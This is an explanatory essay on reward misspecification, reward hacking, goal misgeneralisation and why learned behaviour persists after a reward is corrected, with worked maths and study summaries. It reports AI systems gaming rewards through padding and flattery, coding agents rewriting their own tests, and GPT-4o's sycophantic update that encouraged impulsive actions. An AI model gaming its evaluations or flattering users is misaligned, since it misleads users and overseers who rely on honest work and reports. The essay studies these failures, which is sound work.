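# Reward misspecification and learned behaviour that outlasts its reward, in machines and people

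## Reward, policy and habit in plain terms

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine tries an action, receives a number called the reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned a high reward. Animals and people also learn from rewards, though researchers disagree about how far the mechanism is the same. A well-known weakness of the method is that the reward may favour something other than what the designer wanted, which is called reward misspecification. Behaviour learned through a reward can also continue after the reward has stopped, or after the circumstances that made it sensible have gone, so correcting the reward does not by itself change what the learner does.

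### A learner with two actions

A learner repeatedly meets the same situation and can do one of two things, A or B. A earns one point and B earns nothing. At the start, the learner picks each about half the time. After every try, the training procedure makes any action that earned a point a little more likely, until the learner picks A nearly always, say 99 times in 100. Then something changes and B becomes the right choice.

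A learner's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. With one situation and two actions, the policy is a pair of numbers, such as 50 and 50 per cent before training and 99 and 1 per cent after it. Most policies cover many situations. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a thermostat that earns a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first it switches the heater on and off at random, but after many rounds it may settle on a simple policy of turning the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise. This policy uses the temperature to set the heater and doesn't include the reward, so if the rewards and the training both stopped, the thermostat would keep switching at 70°F.

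The task is what the designer wants achieved, here a comfortable room. The reward signal is the number that training uses to make some behaviour more likely. That number has to be calculated, and comfort is hard to calculate, so the designer uses a sensor reading instead. A measurable stand-in like this is called a proxy. If the sensor hangs over a radiator, the thermostat can receive full reward while the room is cold.

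### How a language model gets its policy

A language model is a neural network that produces text piece by piece. Its policy sits in its weights, the numerical strengths of the connections between the network's units, which developers set in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the usual sequence, which begins with pretraining, when the network learns from billions or trillions of examples of text and other material. The resulting base model is good at continuing a text but poor at answering a question. Lambert shows this by giving a base model from Meta the opening words of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model supplies the name George W. Bush, then continues with text about executive orders, plant breeders' rights and the Gregorian calendar. A model with further training answers the same prompt in two tidy sentences.

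That further training starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates examples of requests with good answers, without any reward. Reward training comes afterwards and takes two main forms. The first uses human judgements. People choose the better of two answers to the same request, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices and give any answer a score, which serves as the language model's reward. (Some methods skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly from the comparisons.) By Lambert's account, InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the early pattern, used about 33,000 requests for its reward model and 31,000 for the reward training itself. The second form uses automatic checks. A program runs the model's code against tests, or compares its final answer in mathematics with the known one, and awards a point if the code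 passes or the answer matches. Training recipes have since grown, and Lambert notes that the leading models of 2026 go through many such rounds.

Both forms of reward rely on proxies. A reward model stands in for the judges, who stand in for the users. An automatic check is more reliable but narrow. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that checking the final answer doesn't show whether it came from sound reasoning or a lucky guess.

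The A/B learner example applies to language models with little change. The request is the situation, a complete answer is the action, and one score usually covers the whole answer. A might be a long answer and B a short one. But a language model starts reward training with strong tendencies from earlier training, many of them worth keeping. Developers usually keep the model close to these tendencies by subtracting a penalty from the reward as its policy moves away from the reference policy, a copy of the model saved before reward training.

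The usual measure of that movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It compares how likely each of the new policy's answers is under the new policy and under the reference policy, then averages the logarithm of that ratio over the answers the new policy gives. The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical, and it grows fastest when the new policy often gives answers that the reference policy almost never gave. People in the field loosely call it a "KL distance", although its value changes when the two policies are swapped. The developer chooses the weight of the penalty, and a heavier penalty keeps the model closer to the reference policy but leaves it less room to increase its reward.

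Once the model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed. Transformer's news article *Teaching AI to learn* notes that telling a chatbot it did a good job has no effect on its weights. The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don’t learn on their own* reports on a March 2026 paper by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik, who regard this as a basic limitation because engineers have to retrain the system whenever conditions change. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers often fine-tune models further after release or connect them to databases of recent facts. Some experimental methods also keep adjusting a model during use. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, describes one called TTT-E2E, which updates parts of the model while it works through a long text, but these updates come from predicting the text and involve no reward.

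If training is still running when B becomes the right choice, the learner could eventually come to choose B. Once training has ended, the learner is no longer learning, even slowly.

### Why A may be the wrong choice

An observer who arrives late sees only that the learner does A when B is right. This can happen in three ways, which researchers often fail to distinguish.

*The reward was wrong from the start.* The signal rewarded A even though B was always the right choice. Wang and colleagues define reward misspecification as a reward's failure to preserve the true objective's ordering. The size of the rewards doesn't matter, so a signal that gives A five points and B six is not misspecified, even if B is really worth ten times as much. When the order is wrong, the reward still climbs during training, but performance on the task stays poor, or improves for a time and then declines. The problem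 goes unnoticed unless somebody measures that performance separately. Lambert's examples are long, confident answers that score well without being more helpful. Such behaviour, which earns high reward but fails the task, is called reward hacking. Misspecification is a property of the signal, so it can exist before any learner has found it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a variant in which the scoring rule is reasonable but the environment has a flaw, such as a software bug that lets the agent skip the challenge altogether.

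*The reward was right, and then the task changed.* A was the right action when it was rewarded. Later, either the designer came to want something else, or the world changed so that the same goal required a different action. For example, the correct answer to who holds a certain office may change after an election. The learner does well on both reward and task until the change, and then its performance on the task drops although its behaviour stays the same. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), another survey, treats the mismatch between one-off training and a changing world as a central problem for language models. The reward signal, if there still is one, may switch to B along with the task. It may also keep favouring A, in which case it has become misspecified.

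*The reward is correct, but the learner learns the wrong rule.* Suppose the task is to press the lit button, and the lit button happens to be A throughout training. Pressing the lit button and pressing A earn the same points, so the rewards don't favour either rule. When B later lights up, the learner presses A. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, the competent pursuit of an unintended goal in new situations despite a correct training reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports an example from a video game in which the only reward was 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters put it elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, dodging obstacles as skilfully as before. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the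 training levels greatly reduced the failure. An agent with this problem performs excellently in training by any measure, then skilfully pursues the wrong goal when conditions change.

In a starker case from *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it could follow a partner that knew the order. When the experimenters substituted a partner that always went in the wrong order, the agent followed that one too and accumulated penalties, even though it could observe them. These were small agents in artificial worlds, but Wang and colleagues cite more recent evidence that shortcuts large language models learn on one task can spread to others and survive later safety training.

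These categories are not always clearly separate. Shah and colleagues also built a small world in which an agent earned reward by chopping trees, and trees grew back faster when more of them were left standing. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster was always better. Once it became good at chopping, it stripped most copies of this world bare. It kept learning, but went through a long period of almost no reward before it began to leave enough trees standing. In runs with no minimum rate of regrowth, the trees died out permanently. Shah and colleagues class this as goal misgeneralisation, but it could also be classed as a changed task, except that the agent's own success caused the change. Wang and colleagues use the terms even more loosely, listing goal misgeneralisation among those that are synonymous with reward hacking or closely related to it. The distinction is worth keeping because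 the remedies differ. Correcting the reward is the obvious remedy when the reward was wrong, but it achieves nothing when the reward was already right and the training situations were too similar. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that both faults can also be present at once.

### What counts as persistence

Persistence is behaviour that continues after a change of reward or task and that a learner trained only under the new conditions would not show. For example, a second learner of the same design as the first might train only under the new conditions, where action B earns the reward. If the old learner still does A and the new one does B, the difference comes from the old learner's history.

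Shah and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind in a grid world with apples to collect, monsters to avoid and shields that destroy a monster on contact. They trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always present and shields were useful, then tested it on episodes of 200 steps. Well before the end of these longer episodes, the monsters were mostly gone and shields had become useless, but the agent kept gathering them. It collected fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. A third agent, trained on episodes of 100 steps, which were long enough to include some time without monsters, behaved almost exactly like the 200-step agent. Without the other two agents for comparison, the difficulty of the game could have explained why the first agent kept gathering shields.

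A learner that does A while the reward still favours A is not persisting, however bad A may be, because a fresh learner would end up doing the same. Persistence can begin only when somebody corrects the reward. Ordinary errors don't count as persistence either. A learner thoroughly trained on B may still pick A once in a hundred tries, but so will a fresh learner given the same training on B.

Losing an ability is different from pursuing the wrong goal. When Shah and colleagues turned the sphere-visiting agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. The agent that followed the bad partner had kept all its skill at navigating. Shah and colleagues' provisional test for whether a model still has an ability is whether a little tuning, compared with learning from scratch, is enough to make it do the task well. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning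 Perspective* (2022) explains that the difference matters in practice because more skill fixes incompetence but can make matters worse in a system with the wrong goal.

Training a fresh twin takes little compute in a grid world. For a leading language model it is usually too expensive, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing one from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Claims that a learned behaviour has outlasted its reward in such models therefore tend to rest on weaker comparisons.

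In everyday speech, a habit is something a person does regularly and without much thought. Experimenters use the word for a response that a situation triggers regardless of the outcome's current value. To test for one, they make the outcome worthless after training and see whether the response continues. Persistence alone does not show that a behaviour is a habit in this stricter sense, because the learner may still be pursuing an outcome, but the wrong one.

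## How a reward signal stops tracking its task

A reward signal can match its task when a designer chooses it and stop matching later, even if nobody has edited it. The learner's behaviour may lead it into situations where the signal no longer matches the task. The people whose judgements the reward encodes may change their minds. Or the designer may reuse a signal that worked well for one purpose for a different one. The learner receives only the reward number, so it isn't told about any of these changes.

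### A proxy that works for ordinary behaviour

Suppose a city wants shorter commutes and controls a few self-driving cars among many human drivers. It rewards the cars for average traffic speed, which is a sensible proxy while people drive normally, because commutes are short when traffic moves fast. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained such a controller in simulation in *Correlated Proxies*, and it learned to block the highway on-ramps. Traffic already on the highway flowed freely and average speed rose, while the cars on the ramps sat still.

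Their definition of reward hacking follows this pattern. It uses a true reward, a number that measures the task itself, which experimenters can compute in a simulator but designers usually can't. A proxy is a reward that correlates positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that a reference policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy gets less true reward than the reference policy.

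The correlation requirement excludes rewards that were never reasonable. Training on the exact negative of the true reward would also make things worse, but nobody would call that exploiting a proxy. The comparison with the reference policy sets a fairly lenient threshold. A language model that pads its answers but is still better than its reference policy has not hacked its reward in this sense, though it has in the looser sense of earning high reward for behaviour that fails the task. An earlier definition by Skalse and colleagues was too strict, because only a rescaled copy of the true reward qualified as a safe proxy.

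Laidlaw and colleagues tested five environments. In each, the proxy reward correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, but training on the proxy alone produced a policy with lower true reward than the reference policy.

| Environment | True reward, reference policy | True reward after training on the proxy alone |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 |
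| Blood glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 |
| Tomato-watering grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 |

These are medians over five runs, and the scales differ from row to row. The language-model row deserves some caution because a larger reward model stands in for the true reward, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that, with enough training, the language model could hack that one too.

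The correlation fails because the highest-scoring behaviour is often behaviour that the reference policy almost never produced. Drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on an on-ramp, so ordinary driving tells a designer nothing about what average speed means when they do. A theorem in the same paper puts a limit on the damage. Measure both gains in standard deviations under the reference policy and let r be the correlation. Let χ² (chi-squared) be a divergence that grows steeply as the new policy spends time where the reference policy rarely went. Then:

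true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a χ² of 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If the policy has to move further to get the same proxy gain, so that χ² is 4, the lower bound drops to −0.25 and the theorem no longer guarantees any improvement.

The divergence in this theorem covers the situations a policy reaches as well as the actions it takes. The KL penalty that developers usually apply to language models compares only actions, so it can miss a slow drift. In the glucose simulator, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step than the reference policy looks almost identical to it, yet the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer but differ for systems that act over many steps.

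### Where true reward peaks

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) traced how language models change during optimisation, which a before-and-after comparison leaves out. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights) in place of human judges. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, held some back for testing and trained smaller reward models on the rest. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

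They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score, so no weights change. In reinforcement learning, the weights do change. Gao and colleagues then plotted gold reward R against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. With the starting reward set to zero, these formulas fitted well:

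- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α controls the early rise and β the later decline. To find the peak in an invented example, let α = 1 for both methods, with β = 0.25 for best-of-n and β = 0.5 for reinforcement learning.

| d | KL divergence | R, best-of-n | R, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.31 |
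| 3 | 9 | 0.75 | 1.35 |
| 4 | 16 | 0 | 1.23 |

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. For this method the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak's divergence of 4 means choosing among about 150 answers. Choosing among more makes the selected answer worse on average. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1, which here gives d = 2.72, a KL divergence of 7.4 and a gold reward of 1.36. By d = 7.39 the whole gain is gone. The small reward model's score keeps rising, so a developer who watches only that score sees steady progress.

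Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula is less certain, because they chose it from several candidates and it can't be right at the starting point, where its slope is infinite. Larger reward models and more comparisons both weakened the decline in gold reward. In their set-up, the KL penalty acted like stopping training early, keeping the policy closer to its starting point without increasing the gold reward at any given distance. They thought this result might depend on their training settings.

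Noise in the score causes part of the shortfall. If a score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, then half of any gain in score is noise. This slows the rise in true reward but can't make it fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were better throughout that data, the reward model learns to favour length, and keeps favouring it well past the point where length helps.

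*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on comparisons. GPT-4's preferences were used in place of true reward. Leaving out the reward model therefore doesn't prevent overoptimization. A simple quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

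Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the height of the peak rises very slowly with the amount of preference data, roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only about 40%. This form explained 97 to 99% of the variation in peak reward with noise-free labels and about 95 to 96% with noisy ones, although plain log M fit about equally well for the smallest reward model. Their theory also implies that the KL divergence a developer allows should grow only with log M. They selected and reweighted answers from a fixed pool and again used a large reward model as the judge, so their results don't yet show that the same law holds for human judges and fully trained policies.

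### Larger learners and sudden drops

Gao and colleagues compared two sizes of language model and found no sign that the larger one exploited a flawed reward more, since both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) had earlier compared many more sizes of policy in simulated control problems and found that more capable policies tended to exploit a flawed reward more.

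Pan and colleagues wrote nine flawed rewards for four environments: highway traffic, COVID-19 restrictions, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. Four of the rewards gave the right terms the wrong weights, four used a different measure of the same concept, such as speed instead of commute time, and one monitored traffic only near a merge. They trained policies of different sizes on each flawed reward and scored them on the true one. For five of the nine, true reward fell as the policies got larger. In four of those five, it fell abruptly when the policies reached a certain size and their behaviour changed, which the researchers called a phase transition.

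The clearest case is a highway merge in which the reward is average speed. Small policies let the self-driving car join the highway, which slows the other cars slightly, while larger policies stop it on the ramp. Stopping it raises average speed, because the cars already on the highway greatly outnumber those waiting to join, but it also raises average commute time. The small policies had behaved acceptably, so extrapolating from them would not have predicted this.

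Pan and colleagues also varied the learner's power in ways besides size. In Riverraid, they trained for longer on a proxy reward that gave too little weight to smooth flying. The true reward rose with the proxy at first and then fell. In the traffic simulator, finer control over the cars' acceleration also lowered the true reward, while the proxy reward stayed about the same.

A reward is misspecified only relative to a stated task, so some of their failures depend on how the task is defined. In the COVID simulation, the flawed reward left out public resentment of early restrictions. Larger models imposed restrictions early, before hospitals filled, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Many people would call that good policy, and it counts as a failure only because the stated task included that resentment. In the glucose simulation, the reward tracked health risk,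 while the "true" reward was based on the patient's expected costs, at $0.32 for a unit of insulin and $1,350 for an emergency visit. Laidlaw and colleagues later reversed these roles, making health the true reward and including the price of insulin in the proxy.

A flawed reward does not always do harm. In another version of Riverraid, policies were rewarded for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, but the true reward was the game score. Larger policies flew better, survived longer and scored more, though some found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level.

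Pan and colleagues also found that a weak correlation between the two rewards mostly didn't explain the failures, since hacking occurred even where the correlation was strongly positive. The exception was average speed at the merge, where the correlation was negative. Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive correlation for much the same reward, but they sampled the behaviour of a model of human driving, while Pan and colleagues sampled that of their own learners. The correlation between a reward and its task depends on whose behaviour is sampled.

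These were small networks. In their 2026 survey of large models, Wang and colleagues describe an escalation as capability grows, from padding and flattery to rewriting the tests that score a coding agent's work. They use this ordering to organise many separate findings, and they don't identify thresholds like those in the traffic simulator.

### Turning scores into preferences

A reward model trained on human comparisons does more than rank answers, because the gap between two scores predicts how often judges will prefer one answer to the other. The standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, is

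P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

If answer a scores 2.15 and answer b scores 1.30, the gap is 0.85 and σ(0.85) is about 0.70, so judges should choose answer a about 70% of the time. With a gap of zero they should split evenly, and with a gap of 2 they should choose the higher-scoring answer 88% of the time. Adding ten points to every score changes none of these predictions, because they depend only on the gaps.

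A reward model is calibrated if these predictions agree with what judges now choose. It can lose its calibration and still rank answers correctly. Doubling every score, for example, turns the gap of 0.85 into 1.7, which predicts an 85 to 15 split where the judges still split 70 to 30. No answer has changed rank, so the reward isn't misspecified. But doubling the reward has the same effect on training as halving the weight of the KL penalty, so the policy moves further from the reference policy.

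Calibrated preference probabilities can produce very noisy labels. When Aouad and colleagues drew labels at random from these probabilities, a third contradicted the gold model's ranking.

### Answers unlike the ones people rated

Suppose judges compared answers of 100 to 300 words and preferred the longer of two answers about 70% of the time when they differed by 100 words. A simple reward model might add 0.85 points per hundred words, which is well calibrated on this data. If reward training then produces answers of 1,000 and 2,000 words, the same rule scores the longer one 8.5 points higher, which predicts that virtually every judge will prefer it. Real judges might well prefer the shorter one. The policy's answers are now far longer than those the judges compared, but the reward model hasn't been updated, and because training uses only its scores, the policy is still rewarded for length.

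*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) analyses this as covariate shift, a change in a model's inputs after training. If a reward model can't represent people's preferences exactly, training gives it the closest approximation it can manage on the training answers. Once the policy writes different answers, a different approximation would be best. Training can therefore miss the best policy even with unlimited comparisons, if they all concern the old answers.

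Developers could update the reward model as the policy moves, and Gao and colleagues worked out the possible gain in theory. If developers cover a distance d in k equal stages and train a new reward model at each stage, the formula predicts extra true reward of β × d × log k. In the invented example above, covering d = 3 in four stages would add 2.08 to the 1.35 from a single stage. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage and that the distances add up, and Gao and colleagues expected it to fail if the stages became too short. Retraining also doesn't reduce the part of the shortfall that comes from noise.

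Later experiments support updating the reward model, with some complications. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025), a policy whose reward model adapted continually to its latest answers improved faster than one with a fixed reward model, on a test of when to comply with a request and when to refuse. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) updates the reward model and the policy in turn, using choices from a simulated judge. It reports that earlier methods of training on fresh feedback collapsed after some number of batches, so fresh feedback is evidently not enough by itself. It also reports that the available ways of preventing this collapse reduce performance somewhat.

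There is good evidence that a reward signal can keep tracking its task throughout a training run. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), the reward was a judge model's estimate of the probability that an answer was correct. Over 100 training steps and 25,600 answers, the average reward stayed four to six percentage points below the true rate of correct answers and never rose above it. The judge had not been calibrated on any of these answers. But the run was short and the model was small, with only 1.7 billion parameters. The questions also had answer keys, and it is much harder to judge whether advice is wise than whether an answer is correct.

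Without an answer key, developers have to look for indirect signs that the reward has stopped tracking the task. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, recommends watching for shifts in the score distribution, disagreement between checkers, and answers that earn unusually high reward but do poorly on independent checks. It also recommends testing the policy with something other than the reward model used to train it.

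### Judges who change their minds

A reward model can become outdated when the judges change, even if the answers stay the same. Suppose that 70% of judges preferred a to b when a developer trained the reward model, and only 55% do now. The correct gap between the two scores has fallen from 0.85 to 0.20, so the reward model exaggerates the preference but still ranks the answers correctly. If support for a falls to 40%, the correct gap is −0.41 and the reward model favours the wrong answer. A stale reward can thus lose its calibration well before it becomes misspecified. The stored scores don't change, so the learner receives the same rewards throughout.

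*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) measured this effect by collecting judgements from the same people over several sessions. The study trained a separate model on each participant's answers from one session and tested it on that person's later answers. For participants whose preferences drifted, the models' errors grew over time in three of the four settings.

How a developer should use people's old answers depends on why they differ from the new ones. If people answer inconsistently but their underlying view is stable, old answers are as useful as new ones, and averaging them all gives the best estimate. If they have changed their minds, that average describes a view nobody holds any more. A single disagreement between an old answer and a new one looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart takes repeated sessions, not a single round of comparisons.

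### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A reward can also go wrong when a developer uses a familiar signal for a new purpose. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. The new version was markedly more sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it not only flattered people but also endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company had recognised the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

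The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is useful as a warning, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong with an answer. But using it as a reward can favour agreement, because people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed that the new reward and other changes in the update had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

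A reward can stop tracking its task even when the primary signal has no fault. In an invented example, the primary signal gives a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.3 and 0.8. The learner receives only a total, the primary score plus w times the thumbs score, so it can't separate the two signals. The candid answer has the higher total as long as w is below 0.8. At w = 1, the candid answer totals 1.3 and the flattering one 1.4, so training favours flattery.

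OpenAI's standard evaluations before release looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in a trial seemed to like it. But such trials rely partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, so a model that had learned to win approval would probably do well. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and the company released the model because of the users' positive response, a decision it later called wrong.

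OpenAI also noted that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. An agreeable answer may do far more harm to someone considering an impulsive decision than to someone planning a holiday. In its first statement, reproduced in a forum post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that the update had given too much weight to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

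This explanation is plausible, but the only support for it is OpenAI's own account. The company described it as an early assessment, gave no weights for the different rewards and reported no experiment that removed the thumbs signal alone. OpenAI also made several changes at once, including to how the model used its memory of past conversations, so how much the thumbs signal contributed is unknown.

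### Whether some reward hacking is unavoidable

Wang and Huang (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* that the apparent remedies for the failures described so far, such as more data, fresher comparisons or better weights, can never be complete. They adapt a 1991 result in economics by Holmström and Milgrom, who showed that workers with several duties shift effort towards those their employer can measure.

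In this argument, an answer has many qualities, such as accuracy, clarity and tact, and an evaluation covers only some of them. The system has limited effort to divide among all these qualities, and each additional unit of effort on one improves it less than the unit before. Its behaviour responds partly to the evaluation and partly to what the designer values. The qualities that the evaluation covers therefore get effort for two reasons, and the others for only one. The others get less effort than they ideally would, which makes the overall result worse than the ideal.

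Suppose two qualities are equally valuable, but the evaluation covers only the first. Each quality equals the square root of the share of effort spent on it, and the evaluation and the designer's values influence the system equally. An even split of effort would be ideal, but the system puts 80% into the first quality and 20% into the second. Total quality drops from 1.41 to 1.34, about 5%, even though the second quality gets 60% less effort than it would under an even split.

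The proof is valid under its assumptions, but it shows less than the title suggests. It measures the shortfall against an ideal, and reward training might still be a great improvement over the reference policy. If the reference policy had put only 5% of its effort into the first quality, its total would have been 1.20. Training would then have raised the total to 1.34, which isn't reward hacking by the definition of Laidlaw and colleagues.

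A more serious difficulty is that distortion doesn't follow from an evaluation being finite alone. The model assumes that some qualities have no effect on the reward at all. Wang and Huang apply this assumption to a reward model that gives one overall score, on the ground that a single number carries only one dimension of feedback. But a single number can depend on every quality at once. In their own model, the designer's objective is one number, a weighted sum of all the qualities, and a reward equal to it would cause no distortion. Distortion arises when the reward omits some qualities or weights them wrongly. The evaluators people can build are very likely to do this, for the reasons in the rest of this section.

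Wang and Huang also acknowledge that the result doesn't apply if the evaluation covers everything that matters. They think this is possible in formal verification, where a program checks a mathematical proof that software meets its specification. They add that the distortion shrinks when effort on a measured quality improves an unmeasured one, as careful reasoning may improve both accuracy and coherence.

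Researchers have argued that incomplete evaluation becomes a bigger problem when a system can use tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. If every pair matters, 10 tools give at least 55 qualities to evaluate, 20 give 210 and 100 give 5,050. An evaluation team that adds five checks per tool would cover 91% of that minimum with 10 tools, 48% with 20 and 10% with 100. The counting is sound if pairs do interact in this way. The further claim that distortion must grow as coverage falls is weaker, because its proof cites an earlier result that shows only that some distortion exists whenever coverage is incomplete. A hundred unchecked interactions may also matter less than one unchecked quality such as honesty.

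The paper reports no experiments, but it proposes giving the same model larger and larger sets of tools and measuring whether the model does worse on qualities the evaluation leaves out.

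## Why a learned response stays after the reward changes

Correcting a reward that favours the wrong action does not change a policy already in use, because the policy's weights normally stay fixed until somebody trains it again. Users of a language model may get a different answer by rewording a request or adding information, but the probability of each answer to the original request stays the same.

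Further training with the corrected reward changes the policy, but sometimes so slowly that the change is hard to see. The speed depends on how the training method converts rewards into probabilities. For a learner with two actions, we can calculate the speed in a few lines of algebra.

### Undoing a strong preference

A language model, like many other learners, computes a score for each possible action and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. With two actions, A and B, only the difference between their scores matters. If z is A's score minus B's, the probability of choosing A is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and z is the log-odds of A, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). At z = 0 the learner picks A and B equally often, and at z = 6.9 it picks A about 999 times in 1,000.

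Most reward training for language models uses policy gradient methods, which change the scores in whatever direction raises the average reward fastest. For a single situation, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the change in an action's score as proportional to

(probability of the action) × (its reward − the average reward).

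Let Δ be A's reward minus B's. A's reward is above the average by (1 − p)Δ, so A's score rises at a rate of p(1 − p)Δ. B's reward is below the average by pΔ and B has probability 1 − p, so B's score falls at the same rate. The difference between the scores therefore changes at a rate of

dz/dt = 2p(1 − p)Δ.

Time here means the amount of training, measured as the number of updates multiplied by the step size. The product p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5 and almost zero when the learner is nearly certain. If a learner hardly ever picks B, a small rise in B's score barely changes its behaviour or its average reward, so the gradient is tiny.

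Starting from p = 0.5, the training time needed to reach a given z is [2z + e^z − e^(−z)]/(2Δ). With Δ = 1, this gives:

| Probability of A | Log-odds z | Speed of change, dz/dt | Training time from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.18 | 6.6 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.020 | 54 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.0020 | 506 |

If B is ten times rarer, the learner needs eight or nine times as much training. Mei and colleagues proved more generally that the gap between the learner's average reward and the best possible one shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of training steps, and that the ordinary method can't beat this rate by more than a constant factor.

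If A and B swap rewards, so that B now earns the point, Δ becomes −1, and at every value of p the learner moves as fast as before in the opposite direction. It needs another 506 units of training to get from 0.999 back to 0.5. For the first 452 of these it still picks A more than 99% of the time. That share falls to 90% over the next 47 units and to 50% in the last 7. Somebody who stopped training after 400 units would find A still at 99.5% and might conclude that the corrected reward had no effect. A fresh learner trained only on the new reward picks B 90% of the time after 6.6 units, while the old one takes 513, and this difference is persistence in the sense defined earlier.

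Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2022), in *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, proved a similar result for separate updates. If n policy gradient updates push a learner towards A, bringing it back takes at least n opposite updates. Developers often shrink the step size as training goes on, which makes the return slower. If the step size shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the update number, undoing 1,000 updates takes at least 2,875.

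Decisions that depend on each other can multiply the delay. Suppose an early choice leads to more reward only if the learner also makes the right choices later. The gradient for the early choice then points the wrong way until the later choices have changed. In an artificial worst case with ten such choices, policy gradient needs at least 512 steps before the first choice improves. Laroche and Tachet des Combes acknowledge that this case exaggerates the problem because it requires rewards that grow exponentially with the number of choices. They also tested a more natural chain, which the learner could leave at any point for an immediate reward or continue to the end for a larger one. Policy gradient was still much slower there than the updates they propose.

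Those updates raise the score of whichever action currently has the highest estimated value, by an amount proportional to one minus its probability. If that action is B and its probability is 0.001, the update is almost at full strength. In the A/B example, A's probability falls from 0.999 to 0.5 in about 4 units of training instead of 506. Supervised fine-tuning on examples of B works in much the same way, because the examples supply B and the learner doesn't have to find it. The disadvantage of the value-based updates is that they ignore how much better the best action is, so noisy value estimates can move the policy back and forth. In randomly generated environments, these updates did worst unless half of the training data came from a separate agent that only explored.

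### When both rewards disappear

A reward can also stop altogether. If A and B both earn nothing, the exact policy gradient is zero at every value of p, because it depends only on the difference between their rewards. The learner continues to choose A 99.9% of the time, however long training runs. The same happens if both earn a point.

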